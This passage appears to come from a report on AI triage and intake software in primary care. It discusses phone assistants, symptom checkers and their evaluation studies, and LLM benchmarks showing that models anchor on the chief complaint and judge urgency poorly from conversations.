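Patients who give up are hard to count. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a woman in serious pain whose call left her in tears. An app had already offered her an appointment a week away, and Emma kept repeating itself. She explained her symptoms, was told to go to an emergency department, and hung up. The surgery's figures count that call as answered. Patients who move to another practice don't appear in the complaints figures. QuantumLoopAI says that more than 90% of patients report an improvement, but if only people who complete a call can give feedback, that figure leaves out those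 with the most to complain about.

The formula also leaves out patients who hang up, because M is the chance that a relevant fact is missing from the care plan, and these patients have no care plan. A study that followed only completed requests could report a low M at a surgery where many callers had given up.

None of this shows that Emma drove away more patients than the old phone queue did. Healthwatch Doncaster notes that people tend to contact it when something has gone wrong, and that almost no surgery counts the callers who give up. One surgery adopted Emma because difficulty getting through was its patients' top complaint every time it asked them. Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI Emma, you're fired* describes a practice whose receptionists were taking 350 to 400 calls a day and which had lost five of its six new recruits, so callers must have been abandoning its phone queue too.

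Surgeries also had very different experiences with these systems. At one, patients who couldn't use Emma came to the building before it opened at eight and took the same-day appointments while callers were still answering questions. The surgery responded by ending same-day booking in person, which removed the only booking method that had worked for those patients. It has since switched Emma off. A practice manager in Barnsley wanted to stop using her surgery's system early on, but after six months she said she would do it again.

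Some of these differences come from each surgery's settings. A surgery can choose how many times callers must ask for a person before they get one, and which words get them transferred immediately. It can also keep a list of phone numbers whose calls skip Emma and go straight to staff. Practice managers value the list highly, but hardly any patients know it exists, and at some surgeries they can join it only by email or online form.

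### Patients who would rather tell a machine

Healthwatch Doncaster also heard from many people, especially younger ones, who much preferred the new system. They liked not having to queue or explain themselves to a receptionist. One woman who works with the watchdog would rather not talk to anyone, as long as she knows a real person will deal with her request. Patients in trials of AMIE and PreA, two chatbots that take a medical history before an appointment, also viewed them favourably.

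This preference could matter most for sensitive subjects. At one practice, receptionists filled in the online form for patients who couldn't do it themselves, and one receptionist told Turner and colleagues that some questions were so personal they made her cringe. A patient might give her a shorter answer than he would have typed. Patients who speak little English often have a relative ring for them, and that relative may be the person they least want to tell. Emma can hold the conversation in the patient's own language and pass on an English version, although nobody at one surgery knew of anyone who had used this function.

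The evidence that people disclose more to a machine is indirect. In Weaver and colleagues' trial, veterans reported repeated emergency visits far more often on a tablet than in conversation. Embarrassment may explain part of that gap, but every patient saw a question about these visits on the tablet, while clinicians may not have asked everyone about them. Veterans reported trouble with medicines more often in conversation than on the tablet.

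Reis and colleagues found that people gave poorer reports to what they believed was a chatbot, but the reports were about headaches and flu, which few people are ashamed of. Software may raise *a* for ordinary details and lower it for embarrassing ones. Anna might find it easier to admit on a form than to her doctor that she has been skipping the insulin he prescribed.

### How a request reaches a clinician

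Once a request arrives, someone has to decide who will deal with it, how soon, and whether the patient gets a visit, a phone call or a text message. For *Choreographing Triage* (2026), Brenman, Spitters and colleagues spent about 600 hours observing these decisions at three English practices between 2022 and 2024. They followed individual requests by placing researchers at different points in the process at the same time.

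Two of the practices used "total triage", in which a doctor reviews a written request before anyone gets an appointment. At the inner-city practice, patients described their problem in free-text boxes, and receptionists filled in the form for people who rang or turned up. All requests went to one inbox, where the triage doctor could face more than 300 in a day, which would leave a doctor working alone for ten hours less than two minutes for each.

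The semi-rural practice began with a questionnaire that could send a patient to an emergency department before any staff saw the request. The tool planned for the NHS App can similarly direct some patients itself. The questionnaire's length frustrated patients and staff, and the practice replaced it with the free-text system. The third practice kept the questionnaire but relied on receptionists for most of the triage and passed difficult cases to a doctor.

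Patients had little influence over the result. The software let them reply to a decision only if the doctor had allowed it, so they put their case as forcefully as they could in the original request. One woman filled every box with a plea in capital letters to see someone. Others had learnt to use phrases such as "severe mental illness" or "complex patient", or to attach photographs. The doctors became wary, and one thought a patient had graphically described vomiting blood to test whether the doctor would call back.

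Fixed menus encourage the same tactics. In *Ask First app makes it impossible to get an…*, a complaint on the patient feedback site Care Opinion, the writer recalls a receptionist telling them to choose "urgent issue", then "ongoing issue", then "other" to get any further. These tactics probably hurt honest patients too, because doctors who expect exaggeration have a reason to discount what they read. That raises *d*, the chance that a clinician ignores a fact they have received.

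Staff had more room to adjust the process. One triage doctor deliberately skipped the next free appointment and gave a later one to a patient who asked for help about twice a week, hoping she would learn to manage more by herself. Another replied by text to a mother who asked for an autism assessment for her child, and directed her to the school system. He said distance can help because it is much harder to turn down someone in distress face to face.

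Both decisions may have been sensible. But a doctor who can't see that a patient is distressed is less likely to ask why, and the Dutch specialists in the interview study described earlier usually learned about a patient's life from something said in conversation. Replying by text therefore tends to raise *c*, the chance that a missing fact stays missing.

Patients who wanted a different decision had more success at the front desk, particularly with staff who knew them. A man with a telephone appointment warned a receptionist that he goes off the phone when he is stressed. She ran upstairs, and the doctor soon saw him in person. At the third practice, an older man who spoke little English couldn't make himself understood, so he repeated the name of a care coordinator from his home country. She knew about his medical and social problems and arranged for a doctor to see him immediately.

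The doctors had reason to keep such exceptions rare, because they considered a single queue fairer than one that rewards persistence. A GP quoted in NHS England's *More than 240 GPs join NHS in North East and Yorkshire* (2025) likewise thinks that having doctors sort online requests has made access more equal. But a separate route for people who don't go online can be unfair to them. At the third practice, they waited much longer for an appointment than online users did.

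Brenman and colleagues point out that all three practices were well staffed and used to digital systems. Other practices may have less time to make exceptions. Gage (2026), reporting on a varied sample of English practices in 2022, found staff overwhelmed by an "explosion" of electronic communication.

### When any doctor can take the request

A shared inbox makes it easy to give each request to whichever doctor is free. One GP told Turner and colleagues that other doctors often picked up requests meant for her. A 68-year-old patient had dealt with a doctor she had never met, and imagined that he wrongly pictured her as "some doddery old fossil".

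Personal continuity gets lost. *Optimising personal continuity for older patients in general practice* (Groot, Schers and colleagues, 2024) defines this as having a provider in each care setting who knows the patient and follows her over time. Such a doctor can fill gaps in a request from memory. Anna's husband is probably registered at the same practice, so her usual GP might well know about his stroke and ask how she is coping, even though the summary doesn't include him.

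In the formula, continuity lowers *c*. The first worked example used invented values that put *c* at 0.8 and M at 60%. If a doctor who knows the patient brought *c* down to 0.5 and nothing else changed, M would be

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 42%.

That is a bigger improvement than the better questions achieved in the same example, where M fell to 48%. The 0.5 is also invented, but the comparison illustrates how a practice could improve its intake form and still do worse overall by sending each request to a stranger.

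Earlier research summarised by Groot and colleagues links personal continuity to better use of medicines, fewer hospital visits and lower mortality. These associations may overstate the benefit. Seriously ill people tend to see more doctors, which would make continuity look protective even if it had no effect. People who stay with one doctor for years may also have more settled lives.

A randomised trial could avoid this problem, but researchers would first need a reliable way to increase continuity. To look for one, Groot and colleagues gave 32 Dutch practices a toolkit of 34 strategies, with starting dates in random order. They asked patients aged 65 and over how well their GP knew them, and the answers barely changed (adjusted difference 0.05 points, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15). The practices had used only part of the toolkit because of the pandemic and their workload. The trial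 therefore can't show whether more continuity would improve patients' health.

Intake software and GPs' working patterns both threaten continuity. GPs increasingly work part-time, in larger practices or as temporary cover, so a patient's usual doctor is often away. Turner and colleagues suggest that software could help by letting patients address a request to a particular GP or by sending certain patients' requests to the same one each time. Those patients may then have to wait longer. Anna could probably wait two days for a doctor who knows her, while someone with new chest pain should see whoever is free. One of the Dutch strategies was a pop-up in the patient's record naming her regular GP. An intake system could show the same name beside each request, but the practice would still have to keep some of that GP's appointments free.

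## How symptom checkers turn answers into an urgency level

In the formula, *b* is the chance that the software drops a fact the patient has reported. Symptom checkers often drop facts because they can use only the answers their designers planned for. Anna could type her whole story into a comments box and still get the same urgency level if no rule uses that box.

### Following a question tree

Finland's national symptom checker, Omaolo, is a typical question tree. According to *Health Care Professionals' Experiences of Web-Based Symptom Checkers for Triage*, the patient chooses the questionnaire that best fits the problem, such as low back pain or a urinary tract infection. The software checks for alarm symptoms and directs anyone who has one to contact emergency care. Otherwise, further questions determine how soon the patient needs attention. Patients can then send their answers to a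 health centre, where staff see a list of requests with urgency ratings.

Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024), in *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, list the 15 questionnaires Omaolo offered when they tested it, on problems ranging from coughs to knee injuries. None was for tiredness, so Anna would have had trouble with the first step.

Further into a tree, one rule can combine several answers. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish checker's rule for children who are drinking or urinating far more than usual, which can be a sign of diabetes. Under Swedish guidelines, these children need assessment within a few hours. The checker extends this to 24 hours if the child has no confusion, headache, vomiting, fatigue, weight loss, abdominal pain or acetone-smelling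 breath.

The designers decided in advance how much risk to accept, and the software doesn't calculate a probability while the parent answers. A family with no car, two hours from the nearest hospital, gets the same advice to seek care within 24 hours as any other family that gives the same answers, unless the decision tree includes a question about travel.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

To set an urgency level, a probabilistic checker can estimate the chance that the patient has one dangerous condition. Each answer has a likelihood ratio, which is how common that answer is among people with the condition divided by how common it is among people without it. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she doesn't:

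posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 × …

The prior odds, set before the patient answers anything, reflect how common the condition is, and the posterior odds take her answers into account. Like the earlier formula, this one assumes that the answers are independent.

Say the condition is dangerously high blood sugar, and the checker recommends same-day care once its probability reaches 10%. With invented figures, the calculation for Anna looks like this:

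| Information | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | – | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| Takes insulin | 2.5 | 0.051 | 4.9% |
| Tired for a month | 1.6 | 0.082 | 7.5% |
| No weight loss | 0.5 | 0.041 | 3.9% |
| Skips her evening insulin (not asked) | 4 | 0.163 | 14.0% |

The three answers Anna gives have a combined ratio of 2.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 2, so the checker ends with a probability of 3.9% and marks her request as routine. Her answer to a question about missed insulin would have raised the probability to 14% and got her a same-day appointment.

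Leaving out the last ratio gives the same result as setting it to 1. The software therefore calculates its result as if people with dangerously high blood sugar were no more likely than anyone else to have skipped their insulin, which no doctor believes.

The 3.9% is still correct as an average. Suppose 40% of people with the condition have been skipping insulin, compared with 10% of people without it, which gives the ratio of 4. Among patients who give Anna's three answers, about 11% will be skipping doses and have a 14% risk, and the other 89% will have a risk of about 2.6%. A study that followed these patients would find that 3.9% of them had the condition, as the checker predicted, although the figure is too low for Anna and too high for most of the others.

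Her husband's stroke makes a missed emergency more dangerous, because he may be unable to call for help if she becomes confused at night. But it is weak evidence about her blood sugar, so even a perfect table might give it a ratio close to 1. A 10% threshold makes sense if missing the condition is nine times as bad as an unnecessary same-day appointment. If missing it is 18 times as bad in Anna's case, her threshold should be 1 ÷ (1 + 18), or about 5%. A checker that uses the same threshold for everyone can therefore estimate her risk perfectly and still set the wrong urgency level.

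### Why designers accept the gaps

Every extra question takes up patients' time, including the many patients it doesn't apply to. Limiting what the software considers also keeps triage consistent, whoever is on duty. When something goes wrong, an investigator can find the rule responsible and correct it for every later patient, which is much harder to do with an LLM's judgement.

Fixed questions also catch danger signs that a hurried person might miss. To test this, Ilicki and colleagues wrote short case descriptions from 69 reports of telephone triage mistakes that Swedish health providers had sent to the national inspectorate. Seven doctors who didn't know where the cases came from then entered them into the checker, posing as the patients. The researchers excluded attempts that didn't match the description, which left 390. The checker chose the right urgency level in 91% of these and a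 level that was right or too high in 94%.

These results suggest that the software could have prevented many of the mistakes, but they don't show that it is safer than a nurse. The test included only cases that a person had got wrong, so it couldn't reveal cases that a nurse would triage correctly and the software wouldn't. The researchers also judged the software against the same national guidelines that its designers had used to write its rules. Some of the researchers work for Platform24, a digital health company.

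The checker set the urgency too low in 25 attempts. Fourteen of these came from the rule about thirsty children, which is deliberately less cautious than the guidelines. The other 11 involved two patients who needed immediate assessment, and in both cases a necessary question never came up because of gaps in the rules.

To cover such gaps, Omaolo ends with an instruction for patients to contact their health centre, or emergency care if necessary, if they have symptoms, illnesses or medicines that the questions left out and that might affect their need for treatment. This helps only patients who know which facts are relevant.

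### Tests on invented patients

Most accuracy studies use vignettes, short and usually invented descriptions of patients. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes how Semigran and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit in 2015. They used 45 vignettes, 15 each for emergency care, a primary care visit and self-care. Two doctors decided on the right answer for each, and another researcher entered the cases into the checkers. Most later studies have copied this procedure.

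*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* repeated the audit in 2020 with the same vignettes. The 22 checkers had a median accuracy of 55.8%, slightly below the 59.1% found in 2015. Choosing among the three urgency levels at random would be right about 33% of the time. The checkers had also become less cautious. In 2015 they set the urgency too high almost three times as often as too low. By 2020 the two errors were about equally common, and the checkers missed more than 40% of emergencies.

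Triage is usually easier than diagnosis because many illnesses call for the same response. A checker that mistakes one minor infection for another may still give the right advice. Liu, Kaila and Koskela cite a comparison in which doctors included the correct diagnosis in their first three suggestions 84.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for symptom checkers. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a 2022 systematic review, found that checkers were generally better at triage than at diagnosis. Average triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across the studies it covered.

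Reviews from 2022 disagree about how well checkers handle emergencies. In one, three studies reported emergencies separately. Two found that checkers triaged emergencies more accurately than less urgent cases (80% against 55% in one study, 63% against 30% in the other), but the third, on eye problems, found the reverse (39% against 88%). *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* concluded that errors become more common as urgency rises. The results probably depend largely on which checkers and illnesses the researchers chose.

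A newer review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), covers 19 studies. Symptom checkers' accuracy in identifying the right level of care ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for people without medical training and 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs. Because symptom checkers vary so widely, a clinic needs results for the particular one it plans to use. Kopka and colleagues advise against either recommending or discouraging such tools in general.

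Vignettes can't tell us much about missing context, because their writers have already decided which facts matter. Ilicki and colleagues dropped five of their cases because the right urgency level depended on information missing from the description. One was a young woman with a cough and a heavy feeling in her chest. The doctors playing her couldn't answer the checker's question about how much activity made her breathless.

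### Tests on real patients

Liu, Kaila and Koskela tested the Omaolo symptom checker on 877 patients at 18 Finnish health centres between 2018 and 2020. Each patient answered the questions and then saw a triage nurse, who judged the urgency before seeing the checker's result. The checker gave the same urgency level as the nurse in 53.7% of cases and one level higher in another 12.9%.

The researchers classed 97.6% of the assessments as safe, using a generous definition that allowed the software's level to be one step below the nurse's. Sensitivity, the share of cases the nurse judged positive that the checker also identified, was only 62.6%. A panel examined the 21 potentially unsafe assessments and found no sign that patients had been harmed, but five of its nine members worked on developing or producing Omaolo.

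The nurse's decision is also an imperfect standard. She could ask questions that weren't on the form, but she could still be wrong, and we can't tell from the study who was right when she and the software disagreed, or whether a relevant fact about the patient's life was missed. If both the nurse and the software would rate Anna's request as routine, that counts as a success in the study even if neither has information about her insulin.

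Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that studies in health centres test these tools in the wrong place. Patients there have already decided to seek care, whereas many people use a checker at home to make that decision. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues would instead recruit people in advance and have them record each episode of symptoms and the care they used. They also consider most existing studies too small.

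### What happens to a practice's workload

Even an accurate checker may not save a practice any work. The best evidence on this comes from ESTEEM, a trial reported in *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014). The trial randomised 42 UK practices and followed 20,990 patients who rang to ask for a same-day GP appointment. In one group of practices, a GP rang patients back. In another, a nurse did so using decision support software called Odyssey. The remaining practices provided usual care.

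| | Usual care | GP triage | Nurse triage with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient over 28 days | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Average length of triage call | – | 4.0 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| Cost per patient over 28 days | £75.41 | £75.21 | £75.68 |
| Patients with an emergency hospital admission within 7 days | 52 | 59 | 69 |

After adjustment for differences between practices and patients, contacts rose by 33% with GP triage and 48% with nurse triage, counting the triage call itself as a contact. Only 21% of the patients triaged by a GP, and 8% of those triaged by a nurse, needed no further contact in the next four weeks. Face-to-face appointments with GPs fell by 39% with GP triage and 20% with nurse triage, but the work moved to the telephone or to nurses, and the overall cost hardly changed.

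Campbell and colleagues found no evidence that triage harmed patients, but the trial was too small to rule it out. The results are compatible with nurse triage lowering the odds of emergency admission by 17%, about doubling them, or anything in between. Eight patients across the three groups died within a week of their request, and independent reviewers found no connection between the deaths and the trial. Patients in the nurse group were less satisfied and found it harder to get prompt care. Receptionists excluded people who couldn't speak English or had difficulty communicating by telephone, so the trial provides little evidence about the patients who may be most at risk from a scripted conversation.

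ESTEEM can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of having a nurse make the call. In *Implementing telephone triage in general practice*, Murdoch, Varley and colleagues (2015) interviewed 44 staff at eight of the practices and found that some experienced nurses ignored the software's suggestions or didn't use it at all. One complained that it had nothing on moles, so she stopped using it for those calls. A nurse at another practice said it had made her think about things she might have forgotten. Both could use their own judgement when the software had a gap, which a patient answering the same questions alone at home could not safely do.

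### A chatbot that follows flowcharts

A newer approach uses an LLM to guide patients through an existing question tree. A study in *Nature Health* tested one such chatbot, from the University of California San Diego, in more than 30,000 simulated interactions. It chose the correct medical flowchart about 84% of the time and followed the steps with over 99% accuracy, according to *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* (Becker's Hospital Review, April 2026). *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains what those figures mean.

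The chatbot uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's 2011 family medical guide. It has three LLM-based components. The first selects a flowchart based on the patient's age, sex and opening statement. The second classifies each reply as yes, no or unclear, and the third rewrites the next question in friendly language. If a reply is unclear, the chatbot stays at the same point in the flowchart and asks again.

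The first component chose the correct flowchart 84.66% of the time. The correct one was among the top three candidates in 95.29% of cases, so the researchers suggest showing patients the alternatives as well. The second component handled 99.10% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably. Each of those replies answered a single question, whereas a patient has to get through a whole flowchart. If a flowchart had eight questions and errors were independent, the chance of choosing the right one and making no mistake along the way would be

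0.847 × 0.991⁸ ≈ 79%.

Newer models would probably improve both figures, since the chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, which is now old. But even perfect scores wouldn't show that the flowchart suited the patient. To create each test case, the researchers gave an LLM the name and description of a flowchart and asked it to write what a patient might say first. They counted the chatbot as right if it picked that flowchart. Every simulated patient therefore had a problem that matched one of the 100 flowcharts. A real patient may have two problems at once, or one that the guide doesn't cover. The chatbot can reply that no flowchart is available and tell the patient to seek medical attention, but it can't detect that it has chosen the wrong one.

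The test of the replies has a more serious limitation for person-centred care. If the chatbot asks Anna whether she has lost weight and she replies that she is up every night with her husband, it should, under its rules, treat this as off-topic, acknowledge it politely and repeat the question. The researchers counted that as the correct response, and the chatbot recognised 98.26% of off-topic replies. A high score here shows that the chatbot reliably returns to its script, even when the patient has said something that should change her care.

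Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions limit the system and that it needs testing with real patients. They suggest adding a third branch to each question for uncertain answers, which could refer the patient to a clinician. A similar branch for unexpected information would have given the system a way to handle Anna's remark.

### The evidence gap in general practice

*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) reports that none of 22 studies evaluated AI triage with real patient data in routine general practice. Nineteen took place in emergency departments or hospitals, and the other three used vignettes or interviews. All 22 come from a single review of AI triage in health care generally (Abualruz and colleagues, December 2025). *Beyond Shiny Toys* (2026), a blog post from the journal's publisher,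 JMIR Publications, overstates this finding as a claim about "0% of published data".

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another systematic review, found four studies with real primary care patients from 2018 to 2024, including the Finnish one. In the Canadian study, 300 patients used a tablet in the waiting room. A Dutch study recruited 4,456 people who had used an app, but could compare the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them. The fourth tested an American tool that dealt only with Covid-19. All four tools followed fixed rules, which may be why they don't appear in Alamoudi and colleagues' review of AI. That review does mention a machine learning model for respiratory symptoms that improved the sorting of patients by risk at clinics in Iceland.

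The evidence from general practice is limited and mostly concerns older, rule-based tools. Few of the studies that Alamoudi and colleagues discuss give separate results by age, ethnicity, language or income. Alamoudi and colleagues use invented figures to show how much an average could obscure differences between groups. In their example, software detects 83% of urgent cases across all four patient groups, but 90% among white patients in the least deprived areas and only 69% among minority ethnic patients in the most deprived areas.

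Alamoudi and colleagues call for trials in general practice that measure delayed diagnoses and avoidable emergency visits. Such trials would show whether AI triage is safe, but they could still miss patients who get the right urgency level and the wrong care plan. To find those patients, researchers would also have to check whether the relevant facts reached the clinician, as Weiner's group did with hidden recorders.

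## How language models judge urgency from a conversation

A large language model can use facts its designers didn't plan for. If Anna tells a chatbot that she is up every night with her husband and skips her evening insulin, the model can use both facts when it sets an urgency level. That could lower *b*, the chance that software drops a fact the patient has reported. But the model's judgement may still be rigid, even after a free conversation. The model may settle on a level when it reads the main complaint and hardly change it afterwards, or its developer may make it reduce a careful answer to one of four letters. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026, mainly on emergency cases.

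### Triage a few turns at a time

Most studies of LLM triage give the model a finished record, in which a nurse has already picked out the important facts. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six models on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, revealed in stages. Each model chose an urgency level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the remaining turns. A model that used the patient's later answers should have become more accurate with each stage.

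The models applied the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale common in US emergency departments. In the version the researchers gave them, it works like this:

1. A patient who needs immediate life-saving treatment, such as help with breathing, is level 1.
2. A patient who could get worse quickly, is confused, or is in severe pain or distress is level 2.
3. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous fluids. A patient who needs none is level 5, and one who needs a single kind is level 4.
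4. A patient who needs two or more kinds is level 3, or level 2 if a vital sign is in the danger zone, for example a heart rate above 100 in an adult.

None of these steps deals directly with a patient's home life, so a high score wouldn't show that a model is good at person-centred intake. The test is still relevant, because a model that makes little use of later clinical facts will probably also make little use of facts about home life, such as a husband's stroke.

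The researchers scored the models with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of ratings and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, give a formula for five levels that amounts to

κ = 1 − [Σ w(a,b) × O(a,b)] ÷ [Σ w(a,b) × E(a,b)], where w(a,b) = (a − b)² ÷ 16.

O(a,b) is the share of patients who have level *a* in the record and level *b* from the model. E(a,b) is the share expected by chance, given how often each level occurs in each set of ratings. The sums run over every pair of levels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

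Suppose the patients and the model's answers are both spread evenly over the five levels. The sum expected by chance is then 0.25. If the model is right for 60% of patients and one level out for the other 40%, the observed sum is 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025, and kappa is 1 − 0.025/0.25 = 0.9. If it is two levels out for that 40%, the observed sum is 0.4 × 4/16 = 0.1, and kappa falls to 0.6.

An LLM wrote 425 of the conversations from de-identified records of US emergency visits, and two experienced emergency clinicians wrote another 50. For the 425 simulated conversations, the researchers could compare how well each model performed on the conversation and on the original record. Gemma and Qwen are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

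| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 4 (larger) | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 (smaller) | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3.5 (larger) | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen 3.5 (smaller) | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

Every model did much worse on the conversations than on the records, and reading the whole conversation instead of just the opening didn't help. The two Qwen models got worse by more than chance would easily explain, and the other four showed no clear change. Scores were higher on the clinician-written conversations, at 0.42 to 0.64 after the opening and 0.48 to 0.63 at the end, but again no model clearly improved. There were only 50 of these conversations, so each score could be off by about 0.2.

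Three clinicians then read 50 of the simulated conversations in the same stages. At each stage they could choose a level or wait to read more, and the models took the same test. The clinicians tended to wait until late in the conversation, while the models most often chose after a quarter or half of the later turns. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, although the paper's abstract gives 0.929 as the highest. The best model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.295, and the two smallest models scored close to zero.

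Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.701 on the 425 records and 0.346 on the conversations derived from them. The 0.295 figure isn't directly comparable with 0.701, because the two come from different models, sets of cases and rules about when to answer. Facts missing from the conversations may explain some of Claude Opus 4.6's drop, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, since the clinicians could work out the urgency level almost perfectly from a sample of the same conversations.

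The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high. Answers were scored against the urgency level in the hospital record, and such records contain many errors. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than five million emergency visits that classed 32.2% as mistriaged, mostly at too urgent a level. The three clinicians, who also co-wrote the paper, had between three months and two years of emergency department experience. Their close agreement with the records suggests that the simulated conversations may give stronger clues to the recorded level than real ones would, although the models mostly failed to use the same clues.

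### Why later answers made so little difference

To find out which turns determined the urgency level, Srirag and colleagues deleted or moved parts of the simulated conversations and ran the models again. Deleting stretches from the first half of the later turns changed the final scores by less than 0.03, while deleting the opening four turns lowered first-stage scores by 0.02 to 0.21. When the researchers moved the opening to the end, scores stayed low until the complaint appeared, then returned to roughly their usual level.

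The researchers call this anchoring on the chief complaint. Anchoring usually means staying too close to whatever came first, which clinicians do too, but here the complaint had much the same influence when it came last. The models seem to give it too much weight wherever it appears. If so, a developer can't solve the problem just by having the chatbot ask about a patient's home life before asking what is wrong.

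The complaint is also hard to remove from a conversation. Without the opening, scores at the end of the conversation were only 0.01 to 0.09 lower than usual, probably because later turns often reveal the complaint. When the researchers asked the models to reconstruct the missing complaint from those turns, the results were fairly similar in meaning to the original.

The models could also find other important facts. When asked to list warning signs in the later turns, Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 per conversation for the most urgent simulated patients and 1.8 for the least urgent. No clinician checked these lists, but one would expect more warning signs in more urgent cases. The models seem to fail when they have to turn the facts into an urgency level.

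For the four open-weight models, the researchers could measure how much probability each model gave to the correct level. They used surprisal,

S = −ln P(correct level | conversation so far),

which rises as that probability falls. Between the first and last stages, average surprisal rose by 0.74 for the smaller Qwen and by 1.82 for the larger Gemma, with the other two in between. A rise of 0.74 roughly halves the typical probability, and a rise of 1.82 cuts it to about a sixth.

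Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements move away from the truth as evidence arrives. The models may instead keep much the same answers and become more confident in them, which also raises surprisal when the answers are wrong. On the simulated conversations, the larger Gemma had the best kappa at every stage but also the highest surprisal, so surprisal reflects something besides accuracy. In the clinician-written conversations, surprisal fell for the smaller Gemma and rose for the other three.

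The researchers tried several simple remedies: switching on the models' extended reasoning, telling them to extract the important facts and plan before answering, and taking the majority of five answers. None of these made the models improve consistently as the conversation went on. Combining different models is unlikely to help much either, because the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers.

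The conversations in this test were short, orderly and mostly written by an LLM, whereas real patients ramble, contradict themselves and return to things they said earlier. The test also used general-purpose models, and their developers have since released newer ones. A model trained to revise its judgement might do better than those tested.

### What models ask about

The nurse's questions were fixed in that test, but Zhu and colleagues let 11 models ask their own. Each model played a triage nurse with simulated patients based on the same database of emergency visits. It was given the patient's vital signs and some of the medical record, and had up to ten rounds of questions to obtain the rest, including the complaint, pain score, medical history and medicines taken at home. Because software checked the patient's statements against the record, the researchers could count how many of the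 available facts each model obtained.

| Facts obtained after | 2 rounds | 6 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts the patient could report | 19–20% | 53–54% | 58–68% |
| Medical history and home medicines | 7–10% | 38–39% | 43–57% |

Most questions were about the complaint, its symptoms and pain. The models were almost identical for the first six rounds, then some kept finding new topics while others gathered little more information. Models that combined detailed questions about symptoms with open-ended ones tended to finish with more facts, although the researchers can't say whether the open-ended questions were the reason.

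The later answers contained useful evidence about urgency, although a triage nurse doesn't need every fact and some patients had long lists of medicines that may have had nothing to do with the visit. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on other patients, and it became more accurate as facts accumulated. After ten rounds it chose the recorded level 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common one. It had an advantage over the LLMs because it could learn how nurses at that hospital assigned levels in practice.

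Models that collected many facts weren't necessarily good at judging urgency. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, obtained the largest share of the facts, 68%. But when the researchers gave every model the same finished conversations, GLM-4.7-Flash's kappa for urgency was 0.052, barely better than chance. Claude Fable 5 obtained 64% of the facts and had the best kappa, 0.517. A developer who tests only one of these skills could choose a model that lacks the other.

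Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which scored 0.400, are newer than the models Srirag and colleagues tested. The two studies used different cases, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 0.517 still allows for many errors. Claude Fable 5 set the urgency too low for 41% of patients, usually by one level.

Zhu and colleagues looked at severe errors, in which a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2. Most models with enough such errors to analyse were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so. The newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, were less confident when they made these errors, so a clinic could use their low confidence as one reason to send a case to a person.

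This benchmark can't show whether a model would discover Anna's circumstances, because the simulated patients could report only facts from particular fields in the hospital record. The record would list Anna's insulin among her medicines, but probably not her reason for skipping it. A model that asked about her nights at home would have used up a question and got no credit.

### Forcing the answer into one letter

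*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of an LLM's triage. The researchers began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with findings such as blood tests and vital signs and one without. They also varied the patient's race and sex and included or left out two other details, which produced 960 answers.

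ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Ramaswamy and colleagues told the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The full prompt is in their supplement.

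Where three physicians had agreed on a single correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health was right for 93% of cases that could wait a few weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within 48 hours. It did much worse at the extremes, choosing too high a level for 65% of the problems that patients could manage at home and too low a level in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%).

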